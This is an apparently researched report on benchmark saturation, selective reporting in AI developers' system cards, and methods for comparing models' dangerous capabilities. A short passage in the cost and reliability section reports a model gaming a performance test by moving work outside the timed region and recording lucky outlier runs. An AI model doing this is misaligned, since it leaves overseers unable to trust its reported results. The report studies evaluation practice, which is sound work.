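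OpenAI's record on hacking tests is mixed in the same way as xAI's. In September 2026 it retired two saturated sets of tests and built a harder version of ExploitBench, but it also added SRE-Bench, which Astra had already nearly saturated.

Google DeepMind relied most heavily on question-based tests in Ho and Berg's 2025 comparison. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro described five biological-risk tests, of which four were marked automatically and one had open-ended answers marked by people. The card reported results on parts of WMDP, which was nearly saturated. But Google DeepMind has also used VCT (then called VMQA), which was far from saturated. Ho and Berg found that none of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta gave clear risk thresholds for individual tests, so readers couldn't tell what score would have worried the company.

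Frontier developers do seem to stop reporting general capability tests once they are saturated. Agarwal and Jain found no reported scores for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 or two leading Chinese models on MMLU or MATH-500, the saturated tests on which Indian models do best. This fits the idea that developers with strong models want tests that show their lead. The pattern may not hold for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a lead is less welcome.

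### The nearest quantitative evidence

Only Akhtar and colleagues directly correlated reporting with saturation. Across their 60 benchmarks, how often a test appeared in developers' reports was unrelated to its score on their saturation index (rho = 0.05, p = 0.73). Rho is a rank correlation, which would be 1 if the most reported tests were always the most saturated and 0 if there were no tendency either way.

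With about 60 benchmarks, the 95% interval for rho is roughly −0.2 to 0.3. This is some evidence against a strong general preference for saturated tests, but not against a moderate one.

A more serious problem is that Akhtar and colleagues counted appearances over nearly four years of reports but measured saturation from recent leaderboards. Suppose developers reported a test 20 times while it had headroom and dropped it as soon as it saturated. The test would count as frequently reported and saturated, even though the developers had done what a critic would want. A test that developers adopted only after it saturated might appear less often.

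The choice of benchmarks also limits what the correlation can show. Akhtar and colleagues kept a benchmark from developers' reports only if it appeared in at least five of them. That removed most of the tests that developers had reported once and then dropped, which are some of the most interesting cases here. They also excluded tests with images, and mostly studied general abilities rather than dangerous ones. Because they pooled all the companies, one developer's preference for tests at the ceiling could cancel out another's avoidance of them.

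Ho and Berg estimated that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. By benchmarks they mean closed-ended questions that a program can mark.

| Developer | Model card | Benchmarks | All biological-risk tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 10 |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 2 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 5 |

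These numbers are tiny and come from one card per company. Even the difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.28). Ho and Berg also treated Anthropic's four LAB-Bench tests as one. Counting them separately would give Anthropic seven benchmarks out of 13, or 54%, and put it slightly above OpenAI.

More importantly, the percentages describe the tests' format, not their headroom. VCT counts as a benchmark but was far from saturated. A trial with human participants doesn't count as one, but scores could still reach a ceiling if the task were too easy. So the percentages don't show whether Google DeepMind (80%) or Anthropic (40%) favoured saturated tests.

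*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses an item response model to put AI models and benchmarks on a single scale, and one of its appendices is the closest thing to a direct study of this question. The appendix separates benchmarks for which at least one of eight developers had published a score from those for which none had. If developers trained for the tests they reported, or reported only flattering scores, their models should look more capable on the first group.

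The models looked slightly more capable, by 0.12 units, or two to three months of typical progress. To check whether this could be chance, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks at random and measured the gap each time. Random splits often produced gaps as large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale. They concluded that there was no statistically significant evidence that developers optimised for tests or reported results selectively.

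The appendix, however, tests whether reported scores exaggerate ability, not whether developers favour tests at the ceiling or the floor. A developer could report honest scores only on saturated tests. Also, only one of the 41 benchmarks listed, Cybench, tests for dangerous capabilities.

The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and therefore harder, so the researchers compared only benchmarks made since 2024. The pattern before that adjustment could mean that developers avoided tests with headroom, or that they took a while to adopt new tests. The data can't separate the two explanations because the split between reported and unreported benchmarks ignores which tests each developer could have run at the time of each release.

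### A study that could answer the question

A direct study would reconstruct the choice each developer faced:

1. For each model release, list the tests that the developer could have run by some fixed date, such as three months earlier.
2. Estimate each test's headroom from the scores published before that date.
3. Record which tests the developer reported and how it used the results.
4. Compare the headroom of the reported and unreported tests.

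The first and third steps can build on existing methods. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) extracts every benchmark named in the main results tables of five developers' release reports, merges different names for the same test, and keeps only benchmarks that appear in at least two of the reports. A study of selective reporting would have to drop that last rule and add tests from research papers and outside testers, because it needs to compare the tests developers reported with those that none of them did.

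*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) has a table showing which of its benchmarks appeared in 11 recent releases, which could serve as a small starting dataset. The table lists WMDP only for Grok 4.1. But it dates Grok 4.20 to its beta release in February 2026, and xAI's April model card for Grok 4.20 includes WMDP. The researchers would therefore need to decide how long after a release to keep looking for results.

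Headroom has to be measured from earlier scores because a developer's own result may have influenced whether it published that result. Using later scores would also be unfair to a developer that chose a good test shortly before it saturated.

Here is an invented example. A developer could have run 20 tests, eight of them saturated. It reports six, and five of those are saturated. If it had chosen at random, it would have reported 2.4 saturated tests on average. There are 38,760 ways to choose six tests from 20, and 700 of them include at least five saturated tests:

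P = (C(8,5) × C(12,1) + C(8,6) × C(12,0)) / C(20,6) = (672 + 28) / 38,760 ≈ 1.8%

C(8,5) is the number of ways to choose five tests from eight, which is 56. A probability of 1.8% looks suspicious, but it's the answer to a rather artificial question, since no developer picks tests out of a hat. More realistic assumptions change it a lot:

| Assumption | Chance of at least five saturated tests |
|---|---|
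| The developer could equally well have chosen any of the 20 | 1.8% |
| It kept four saturated tests from its previous card and chose two more at random | 45% |
| It could afford only ten of the tests, seven of them saturated | 33% |

In the second row, the developer needs only one more saturated test from the 16 that remain. In the third row, most of the tests the developer can run are saturated, perhaps because the harder ones need specialists to mark the answers.

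A good study would collect data on confounders, other factors that affect both a test's headroom and the chance that a developer reports it. These include the test's age, its cost, whether the developer had access to it, and whether the previous card included it. The researchers could then compare tests that were similar in these respects.

Adjusting for the previous card could hide a real preference if the developer kept its old tests because they had stopped being informative. Studying additions and removals separately would help. Anthropic looks good on that measure for its hacking tests, since it removed tests it considered saturated and added ones with headroom.

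Researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as an uninformative test. Suppose that four of the 12 unsaturated tests in the example are at the floor, leaving eight informative tests, of which the developer reported one. Random choice would include one or none of those eight about 19% of the time, so a report that looks suspicious when only saturated tests are treated as uninformative looks unremarkable when tests at the floor are too.

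One release will rarely be enough to show bias. If 20 unbiased releases each had a 1.8% chance of producing a result this extreme, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one would. A smaller preference is harder to detect. If a developer reported three saturated tests on average, instead of the expected 2.4, it would take about 23 releases of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference. In practice it would take more, because successive cards repeat many of the same tests.

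### Why an omitted test doesn't prove a motive

Even a well-designed study would only show a pattern in which scores developers report, not the reasons for it. Agarwal and Jain point out that a missing score can mean that the developer didn't run the test, ran it and didn't publish the result, left the result out for strategic reasons, or considered the test irrelevant. The public record usually doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

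It's also easy to mistake a reported score for a missing one. Agarwal and Jain wrote that Anthropic didn't publish results on the programming test DeepSWE, and used this as an example of how selective reporting can make a capable model seem absent. But the system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on DeepSWE. Before treating a test as unreported, researchers would need to search system cards, appendices and later corrections, and have a second person check.

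Including a saturated test does not prove that a developer wanted to mislead anyone. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench, but warned that the test was no longer informative enough. A simple count of saturated tests would treat this the same as using the score to argue that the model was no worse than others, so the study should record how each developer used its results.

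Evidence of motive would have to come from other sources, such as internal documents or people who were involved. For capability scores, *The Benchmark Trap* cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Comparing published tables could not have established this by itself.

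*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, identifies selective testing and disclosure as a problem. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that developers publicly commit in advance to which results would indicate a substantial increase in risk. If a developer named its tests in that commitment and then left one out, outsiders would at least know that it had planned to run the test and could ask why it was left out.

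## Ways to restore a comparison between developers

A reader who wants to compare two developers' models needs a measurement that separates them. When a test no longer does, the obvious remedy is a harder one.

### Harder tests

Hard questions take a lot of work to write. The AI company Cognition built FrontierCode to test whether maintainers of open-source projects would accept a model's code. According to *Claude Fable 5, or Mythos for the masses*, more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. The main set has 100 tasks, so the work took at least 4,000 hours, or about two working years for one person.

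This left plenty of headroom. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the main set, and on the hardest subset it scored 13.4% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5. But the cost limits the number of tasks, and a small test is imprecise. Even if the hardest subset had 100 tasks, Opus 4.8's lead there would be only 1.7 standard errors.

Expert effort doesn't guarantee a sound answer key. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI corrected 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its very difficult mathematics test. Scores rose after the corrections, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

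A hard test may not stay hard for long. In June 2026, Epoch AI described ExploitBench as a new hacking test with room for higher scores, and by September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it. If a team needs a year to write and check its questions, models could saturate the test before it is finished.

Biology tests have a more basic limit. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a 2026 post on leaving the top job in SecureBio's AI group, Donoughe argues that tests made from expert knowledge stop working once models outperform the best experts. One expert has to write the correct answer and another has to check it, and if the model knows more than both, a disagreement with the answer key no longer shows that the model is wrong.

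An answer key pooled from many specialists should stay useful until models answer most questions better than a specialist in each question's topic. That point may be further off than experts' average scores suggest. Experts average below 15% on World-Class Bio, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, but the key needs only one specialist per question who knows the answer.

Hacking largely escapes the problem, because software can check whether an exploit works even if no human could have written it.

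### Questions with no published answer

Donoughe's way around the limit is to set tasks that are too hard for experts but whose results people can still check. For example, a model can predict how an original experiment will turn out, and people can compare the prediction with the actual result.

OpenAI has tried a small version of this, called Bio-Probe. According to the company's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), it uses 21 experimental results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet made public. The model receives a description of an experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

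With 21 results, such a test can detect only large differences. If two models each got about 70% of the outcomes right, the standard error of each score would be 10 points, and the gap between them would have to reach about 28 points to be significant in an unpaired test. Anthropic reports a similar exercise on an unpublished machine-learning problem, in which Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights and Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.52 for that difference.

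These tests also work only once, because publishing the results opens them to contamination. Open problems in mathematics have the same weakness, since the first published solution ends the test. A new model therefore needs a new batch of questions, which may be easier or harder than the old one.

The fairest way to use a batch of questions is to give it to every developer's model at the same time, before anyone publishes the answers. Testing the same older model on each batch would help to show whether the questions had become harder.

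Experiments can't settle every comparison. Donoughe points out that the value of a new idea, theory or research direction may take years to emerge, and thinks the most consequential science is of this kind. Testers still rely on opinion to judge how well models can do such work. Turner quotes two pandemic experts who tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI by trying to get it to invent new biological threats, and who judged it weak at this. Their judgment is useful evidence about one model, but a comparison would require the same experts to test its rivals, ideally without knowing which was which.

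### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another approach is to combine many tests, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does for general ability, so that no single test has to cover the whole range. The ECI's method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which fitted a statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the two-parameter item response model described earlier, with whole benchmarks in place of questions. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability at which a model is expected to score 50%, and a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

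An invented example shows how overlapping tests link models that have no test in common. Both tests have a slope of 0.1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 130:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 130 |
| B | – | 27% | 140 |
| C | 88% | 50% | 150 |

C scores 88% on the easy test, which puts C at 150, 20 points above that test's difficulty. C scores 50% on the hard test, so the hard test's difficulty must also be 150. B scores 27% on the hard test, which puts B 10 points below that difficulty, at 140. So B comes out ahead of A, although they never took the same test.

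That conclusion depends entirely on C. If C had memorised some of the easy answers, the calculation would place C too high, so it would also place the hard test and B too high. The link is also unreliable near a ceiling. If C had scored 98.5% on the easy test, a rise to 99.5% would move its estimated position by 11 points. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after adjustment for each test's range.

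Here are the highest-scoring models from seven developers among those Epoch AI lists up to 2 August 2026:

| Developer | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 152.5–157.1 |
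| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 152.1–156.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 152.4–155.9 |

The index separates Anthropic and OpenAI from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but not from each other. Fable 5 leads by 0.8 points, and each interval is about six points wide. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so that lead equals about three weeks of progress.

The same figures give a rough idea of how long a new test will last. ARC-AGI, the puzzle test, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. At the recent pace, that takes 11 months. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the same rise would take about two and a half years. Suppose a test takes nine months to build, and the best model at the start would score 20% on it. By the end, the best model would score about 69% if the test had a slope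 like ARC-AGI's, but only 37% if it had one like WeirdML's. A test will probably last longer if its questions range widely in difficulty than if they are all as hard as possible.

Combining tests into one index doesn't remove the need for hard tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet. Developers can also inflate the index by training for particular tests or publishing only flattering scores. Epoch AI reduces this risk by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards.

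### What one number leaves out

A single scale makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and they mostly do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests across 17 benchmarks. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one general factor explained only about half of the variation in scores. A weaker second factor, of borderline statistical significance, mostly distinguished Claude models, which were good at agentic tasks and worse at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's advantage in software engineering has lasted, while its gap in mathematics may be narrowing.

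The general index can hide large changes in a dangerous capability, which is a serious limitation. If training raised a model's score by 20 points on one virology test out of 40 equally weighted tests, its general score would rise by about half a point, far too little to notice. The general index also has almost no hacking tests, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, so Epoch AI added 34 to make a separate Cyber ECI.

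In June 2026, an early version of the separate scale, based on about 15 benchmarks, put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. But Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated test of finding flaws in source code, so the scale mostly measured how well models exploit flaws they have been told about. Epoch AI also adjusts its domain scales to rise at the same pace as the general one, so they can't show whether hacking ability is growing faster than mathematical ability.

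In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic used its own version of the index to check whether AI was speeding up its research. It reasoned that if its models weren't improving faster than before, AI couldn't be causing an acceleration. It fitted the index to about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the two periods.

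Anthropic couldn't rule out an acceleration from the index, so it turned to other evidence. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that human research explained the gains it could identify. Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic says that few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could change the result. Its scores also aren't comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

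### Cost, speed and reliability

When two models solve the same tasks, one may still do it more cheaply, faster or more consistently. *AI #172* quotes the computer scientist Dawn Song, who put Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Composer 2.5 in the same performance cluster on Agents' Last Exam, a test built from real professional projects. Their costs per task were about $15.70, $3.80 and $1.33, respectively.

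A twelvefold difference in cost matters to anyone planning to run thousands of attempts, including an attacker. But prices reflect what a company chooses to charge as well as how much computing its model needs. Counting tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, avoids the pricing problem, though companies divide text into tokens differently. Testers also have to count the money spent on failed attempts, or a model that gives up quickly on hard tasks will look efficient.

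Some measures have no fixed maximum. Anthropic stopped reporting AI research tasks scored from 0 to 1 because they no longer distinguished recent generations of models, and kept tasks such as speeding up a piece of code. With the standard supporting software, the best speed-up was 252 times for Claude Opus 4.5, 190 times for Opus 4.6 and 399 times for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had reached 427 times with experimental software, so the software could matter more than the model.

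Cheating and luck can also raise open-ended scores. In a related test, Mythos Preview moved the calculation outside the part of the program that Anthropic was timing, and Anthropic excluded such runs. During ordinary work, the model reran identical code many times to get a lucky measurement, then recorded an outlier as its new best. The median of several runs is harder to inflate this way than the best result.

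Reliability is simpler to compare because evaluators can repeat the same tasks. Suppose two models succeed on 99% and 95% of attempts. If each tries 40 tasks once, they will fail about 0.4 and 2 times on average, a difference too small to tell them apart. If each tries every task 20 times, they will fail about 8 and 40 times, and the difference will be clear unless a few tasks account for nearly all the failures. Repeating the same tasks doesn't measure how the models perform on harder ones.

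### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can run one current test on several companies' models with the same software and rules. Irregular's CyScenarioBench comes close to this, and Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the scores different developers had published by June 2026 were comparable. Claude Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. These scores are much better evidence of Anthropic's lead over those two models than scores from five different setups would be, though Gemini 3 Pro was seven months old by June 2026.

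Irregular has since built a harder suite. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that established tests were becoming weak at locating the upper end of the best models' abilities. FrontierCyber's 226 challenges use real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws, so a model may have to discover a flaw that nobody knew about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models:

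| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 38% (86 of 226) | 15% (34 of 226) |
| – Easy | 63% | 14% |
| – Medium | 30% | 15% |
| – Hard | 39% | 17% |
| – Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 59% | 27% |
| Atomic: network attacks | 100% | 94% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 100% | 85% |
| Atomic: evading detection | 52% | 51% |

Astra is at the ceiling on two parts of the older Atomic suite. Its lead on FrontierCyber is 5.7 standard errors, and its score there is still well below the maximum. Its lead on CyScenarioBench looks larger, but that benchmark has only ten scenarios, so the lead could be as little as 1.5 standard errors.

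FrontierCyber's difficulty labels need to be revised, since Astra and Sol both did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The suite will also be difficult to keep stable, because Irregular reports the flaws that models find to the people who can fix them, and a later model may then face a different target. Irregular tested Astra and Sol on the same snapshot to make the comparison fair, and it would have to do the same with Claude or Gemini models before FrontierCyber could rank developers.

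AISI has run its simulated network attacks on several companies' models. Mythos Preview finished the industrial control simulation in three of ten attempts, and no other model tested by then had finished it. But comparing three out of ten with zero out of ten for any one of those other models gives a p-value of 0.21. Epoch AI couldn't add the result to its hacking scale because AISI hadn't published the average number of steps that Mythos Preview completed.

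SecureBio compares companies' models on biology, and it withholds one newer test, ABLE, from developers to make it harder for them to train for it. ABLE measures whether a model can use specialised biological AI tools to make a human virus or other pathogen more dangerous.

All these comparisons still depend on every developer providing a version of its model that doesn't refuse.

### Trials with human participants

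Even a precise ranking of models leaves open how much they help people, which uplift trials measure by comparing people with and without AI.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial of this kind on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, were each assigned to one condition and worked on longer tasks, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with AI access could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

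AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet:

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

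The exception was the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, where experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. AI made no clear difference on a long virology design task, perhaps because the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper.

The models often did better alone than with a novice. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, almost twice the score of novices who could consult it. This makes it harder to compare developers, because people who ignore good advice make a strong model look more like a weak one.

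The trial also couldn't have ranked the companies, because participants could use all of the companies' models at once. A comparison would need a separate group for each model. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 28% and 35% accuracy, each group would have to give about 690 answers, even if every answer were independent.

New models come out faster than researchers can do this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through the data collection, and only 11% of participants used it. By June 2026, the best model on the ECI was 15 points above o3, which is more than a year of progress at the recent pace.

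Computer-based results may not carry over to the laboratory either. Musheno describes a trial in which AI gave non-experts 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. In a 153-person laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on completing several stages of work. Trials like these are best used occasionally, to check what a given score on a faster test means for real people.

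### Retiring tests and publishing the results

A saturated test still has uses. Irregular lists confirming that a model has reached a certain level, catching a loss of ability, comparing smaller models and measuring specific skills. So a developer should retire a test from particular uses instead of simply deleting it from the system card. Four rules would make this easier to follow:

1. Set the retirement condition before testing the new model. For example, stop using a test to rank models once it could no longer distinguish the leader from a clearly better model.
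2. Stop using a test in a rule-out argument as soon as a model passes it, and say what evidence replaces it.
3. Run the old and new tests together on at least one generation of models, including a rival's if possible, while both still give scores away from the floor and ceiling. Otherwise nobody can join the two records.
4. Keep running the old test occasionally if it is cheap, and label the result as a minimum check.

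Anthropic did much of this with its AI research tasks. It also said that it hadn't used the remaining tasks to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold.

A benchmark's retirement is also a good time to publish question-level results. For harmless tests, developers can release everything, as Epoch AI does with a viewer that shows models' outputs for the tests it runs. Other researchers can then check the answer key and do the paired comparisons that total scores don't allow.

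For hazardous tests, a developer can replace each question with a code number and publish a table with one row per attempt. Each row would give the model version, the setup, the cost, and whether the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or refused. If an outside evaluator gave every developer the same code numbers, anyone could compare their models question by question without seeing the questions. A few questions might still be too sensitive to include, if knowing that a model answered them correctly would help an attacker. The evaluator could leave those out of the table and report only how many there were.
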